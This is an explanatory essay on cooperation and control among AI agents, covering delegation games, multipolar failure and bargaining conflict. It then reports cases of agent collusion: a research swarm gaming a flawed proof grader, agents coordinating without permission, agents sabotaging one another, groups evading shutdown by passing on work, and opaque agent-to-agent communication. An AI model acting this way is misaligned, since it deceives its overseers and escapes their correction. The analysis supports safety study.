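*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives this argument a mathematical form. In a *delegation game*, each person (the *principal*) hands a decision to one AI agent, and the agents then interact. The principals can lose out because an agent does not act as its own principal wants (a failure of *control*) or because the agents do not work well together (a failure of *cooperation*).

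In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the beach road.

| | Car 2 takes the motorway | Car 2 takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes the motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes the beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

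Suppose each passenger values the trips exactly as their car does, so control is perfect. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If one car took the beach road instead, the average would rise to 4, but its passenger would get only 2.

Cars that make this trip every day could take turns, which would give each passenger an average of about 4 points. Each day, the car due to take the beach road could gain 1 point by joining the other on the motorway. If doing so ended the arrangement for good, taking turns would be the better choice whenever the discount factor is above 1/3.

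Sourbut and colleagues divide control and cooperation further, into alignment (what the agents want) and capability (what they manage to do).

| | Problem of alignment | Problem of capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | A car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the view | A car miscalculates which route is better |
| **Cooperation** | Both cars want the motorway to themselves | The cars cannot plan or communicate well enough to avoid congestion |

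The paper defines a measure from 0 to 1 for each of these four properties and proves that the measures are independent, so fixing any three still allows the fourth to take any value. A developer could therefore perfect a car's driving and its alignment with its user without making it any better at taking turns with other cars.

Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best possible average. In simplified notation, it is

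shortfall ≤ M + r[E + (1 − C)(W* − W₀)] + D.

- M measures how far the agents' preferences differ from those of their own principals.
- E is the loss that the agents' individual mistakes can cause.
- W* is the agents' best possible average payoff, and W₀ is their average in the worst equilibrium.
- C is their collective capability, which is 0 if they do no better than that equilibrium and 1 if they close the whole gap.
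- r converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale.
- D arises when the agents give the principals' interests the wrong relative weights.

For the two faithful cars, M, E and D are all zero and r is 1. The shortfall is then at most (1 − C)(4 − 3), which is 1 point if the cars cannot cooperate at all and 0 points if they cooperate perfectly.

The term D matters even when alignment and capability are perfect. Suppose one deal gives the first principal 4 points and the second 0, while another gives them 3 each. If the agents reach agreement by weighting the first principal's points ten times as heavily as the second's, they choose the first deal (40 against 33), although the second has the higher total. Each agent still ranks the deals exactly as its principal does. Perfect alignment and capability therefore guarantee only that no other deal would be better for one principal and no worse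 for the other.

### How faithful agents can lose almost everything

Two people can each have perfect control of their own AI agent and still lose almost everything they could have gained. Sourbut and colleagues first prove this with an extreme version of the prisoner's dilemma. A player gets 1 for defecting against a cooperator (T), 0.99 for mutual cooperation (R), 0.01 for mutual defection (P) and 0 for cooperating against a defector (S). Two faithful and faultless agents both defect, so their principals get 0.01 each instead of the 0.99 each they would have got if both agents had cooperated.

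In this game the principals' interests clearly conflict, but a second proof uses principals who want nearly the same thing. They play the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player names a whole number, here from 2 to 100. If both name the same number, each gets that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. The players' payoffs never differ by more than 4 points, so both would much rather name high numbers together than low ones.

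But if both name 100, either can get 101 instead of 100 by naming 99. The other then does best by naming 98, and the same reasoning continues down to 2, where a player who named anything higher would get 0. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2. The table shows what the players lose at this equilibrium, as a share of the range between a player's lowest and highest possible payoffs.

| Highest number allowed | Best outcome for each | Equilibrium payoff for each | Share of range lost |
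|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 73% |
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 99.7% |

As the game grows, the players' preferences become almost identical by Sourbut and colleagues' measure, while the loss approaches 100%. The measure compares how both players value every outcome, so a difference of 4 points in 1,000 hardly affects it. But each agent chooses by comparing neighbouring outcomes, and a single point is enough to determine its choice.

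The proofs show that such games exist, but not how common they are. Learning agents also do not always reach the equilibrium. Morri and colleagues' two PPO learners, for example, stayed well above it.

Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random delegation games with about ten outcomes each. The principals did better as any of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, because agents can coordinate fairly easily when there are few outcomes. Capability was also harder to estimate from observed play than alignment was. An evaluator has to watch the agents both alone and together to separate an agent's own skill from the group's.

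### Failures with no single culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) argues that aligning or shutting down particular systems may not prevent a disaster when many systems compete. In his main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for boards and regulators to follow. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive.

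Critch tells several versions of the story. Companies automate management first in one and engineering first in another, but the ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever takes the next step. He proposes reducing the competitive pressure and giving AI systems strong preferences against harming or sidelining people. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

Critics object that the systems in this story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they pursue production although their shareholders would rather stay alive. They add that a loyal system would warn its board. This is true of the story, but a similar decline could happen with loyal systems. If regular checks by the board slow a company down, each board gains by checking less often than its rivals, although all the boards would prefer that everyone kept the checks. As they check less, the boards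 gradually lose control, even though the systems follow their instructions.

Loyal systems could also warn governments of where this was heading, and a few governments have the power to stop it. A catastrophe would then happen only if leaders ignored the warnings or failed to agree on a response, or if their systems misjudged the danger. Aligning individual systems well therefore removes many of the paths to disaster in Critch's story, but not those in which people fail to agree.

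### Could capable systems solve the problem themselves?

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article for the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, Torges argues that even aligned and highly intelligent systems could fail to reach agreements. He compares them to the governments in the Cuban Missile Crisis, which came close to nuclear war even though both sides regarded it as a catastrophe.

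Greater intelligence might not help if the agents have different ideas of an acceptable deal. Suppose two agents are dividing territory worth 100 points. The first learned to bargain with partners that accept 30, so it offers 30. The second has committed to refusing anything below 45 so that others cannot exploit it. If its refusal starts a war that leaves each side with 20, both would have preferred a split of 70 and 30, or of 55 and 45. Agents can also differ in their beliefs, so that one mistakes the other's serious threat for a bluff.

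Torges considers such mismatches more likely between systems that different developers train separately. Training together penalises agents that fail to agree, but it prepares them only for partners like those they trained with. Torges cites research by Henrich and colleagues that found similar differences among people. In the ultimatum game, Western university students offered 42% to 48% of the sum on average, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%.

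An optimist can reply that aligned and capable systems will design the means to cooperate themselves. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested could already write contracts that made cooperation profitable. Uncooperative systems would also have a reason to change. Suppose an agent can switch to cooperating only with partners that provably do the same. With the usual payoffs, it loses nothing when it meets a defector and gets 3 instead of 1 when it meets an agent like itself, so the switch is worthwhile even if there is only a small chance of meeting one.

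This reply is convincing for the prisoner's dilemma, where equal cooperation is the obvious agreement. It is weaker when several deals would benefit both sides but each side prefers a different one. Any rule for choosing between the deals favours someone, so the agents must first bargain over the rule, and then over how to choose the rule. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". He grants that reasonable agents might find a principle they can both accept, but he sees no guarantee that training will produce such agents.

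The order of events matters too. Agents may make irreversible commitments before they have a reliable way to cooperate, perhaps because each hopes to commit first and force the other to adapt. An early conflict could also leave people unable to correct a system that had misunderstood what they wanted. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) therefore sets out the conditions under which research on such conflicts would help.

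Torges thinks developers are better placed than their future systems to settle these questions, partly because the developers know less. A developer that cannot tell which bargaining rule will favour its system has little reason to fight over the choice, but it can still see that a war would be bad. Developers could make their systems compatible, for example by training or testing them together before release. They could also build one joint system, which would remove the bargaining between systems, but they would have to agree on whose wishes it should follow.

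Developers can begin such tests with existing models. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose one method for checking whether a model resists exploitation and cooperates with copies of itself, and another for predicting the outcome when people send agents to act for them in social dilemmas. Anthropic reports that current agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with clear requests and results, but have trouble when they must treat each other as lasting peers with separate goals.

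### When agents cooperate too well

Agents that can communicate, make credible promises and punish defectors can use the same skills against other people. Agents that can agree to take turns using a motorway can also agree on a minimum price, as some learning programs and language models have done. Cooperation between agents at the expense of their users, rivals or overseers is usually called *collusion*.

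Testing agents one at a time may not reveal this danger. Anderson argues that safe agents do not necessarily make a safe group, and cites a finding by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group can fail to accept correction even when each of its agents accepts it. For example, if every agent stops when told to but first passes its unfinished work to another agent, the work continues even though each agent has obeyed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also describe group failures that cannot be reduced to the behaviour of individual agents.

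In 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated without permission during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the incident changed how researchers and executives think about safety.

Training agents to ignore their peers would not fully solve the problem. Anderson points out that agents should resist bad ideas that spread through a group, but that an agent too attached to its own task may resist correction or take extreme action to finish the task. The Claude agents that sabotaged one another over a programming language were too attached to their own tasks.

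### A hundred agents and a flawed grader

In September 2026, Google DeepMind reported both collusion and resistance to it in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An automatic grader checked the proofs. The agents could use a public board, private messages and a shared library, where the system posted every proof that passed. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that it would earn no credit.

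In the first 57 minutes, the group solved 37 problems with valid proofs. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader, and the library displayed its false proofs alongside the valid ones. Other agents studied the false proofs and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Cheated despite the instructions |
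| Converts | 5% | Refused or hesitated at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and reported or opposed it |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working and did not notice |

Of the 38 agents that responded to the cheating, 24 resisted it and 14 cheated, but the resisters could not stop it. They warned other agents, filed bug reports and asked the organisers to cancel the false results. One announced a boycott, which could only leave more of the problems to the cheats. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that nobody was monitoring the complaints channel during the run. The agents also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it.

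The contest's rules put honest agents at a disadvantage because each problem went permanently to the first agent whose proof passed. An honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and then lose the problem to a cheat. Some agents that switched to cheating also saw that nobody had punished the cheats, and one concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Honest agents had little reason to stay honest, just as a cooperator has little reason to keep cooperating when defection has no consequences.

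The library spread the cheating, but the whistleblowers also discovered the fraud by reading it, and they used the board and private messages to warn others. The Indian Express quotes the researchers' argument that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones. The researchers recommend open channels that people can audit, penalties that increase for repeated offences, and rules that the agents help to make. They did not test these remedies in the original run, so the argument for them is based on what the whistleblowers lacked.

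The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in other independent runs, so it was not a single accident. The proportions could change with a different model or contest. One whistleblower guessed that the researchers had planted the open problems to test its alignment, so part of the resistance may have come from agents that expected to be watched.

Training can also change agents' willingness to report wrongdoing. In Avalon-M1, agents trained on a collective reward became more helpful to their teammates but, in most cases, less likely to report dangers to outsiders. A developer who measured only teamwork would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in reporting.

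### Who bears the cost, and who agreed?

The same kind of agreement between agents can be welcome or harmful, so we can't judge whether cooperation is good by how much of it there is. It is more useful to ask who it leaves worse off and whether those people agreed to it.

| Cooperation between agents | Who bears the cost | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars take turns on the motorway | Each passenger, on alternate days | Yes, if the passengers accepted the plan |
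| Sellers keep prices high | Customers | No |
| Agents settle a dispute between their users by a tournament | The users who lose | No, unless the agents asked them first |
| Agents copy a way to cheat | The researchers and the honest agents | No, the researchers had forbidden it |

Whether anyone told the agents to cooperate is a less reliable guide. Nobody had asked the DeepMind whistleblowers to organise, but they were defending a rule the researchers had set. Members of a price cartel, however, may be doing what their owners want.

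A delegation game can miss this kind of harm because it counts only the welfare of people who have agents in it. If the principals are two sellers and their customers have no agents, a price agreement that raises both sellers' profits looks like successful cooperation. Anyone using such a model to judge whether cooperation is desirable therefore has to include everyone the cooperation affects, including people without agents.

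Consent cannot mean that everyone affected has a veto. If two small firms' agents share delivery vans and lower their prices, a larger rival loses business without having agreed to anything. Most people would still accept this, because customers gain and the rival remains free to compete. In such cases, people need to agree only to general rules, such as competition law, that permit some kinds of cooperation and forbid others.

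People can apply either test only if they know what the agents have agreed to. Anderson warns that training agents to cooperate under tight limits on messages may encourage them to communicate in ways that people find harder to interpret and monitor. An overseer might then see that two agents had reached an agreement without being able to tell who would lose from it.
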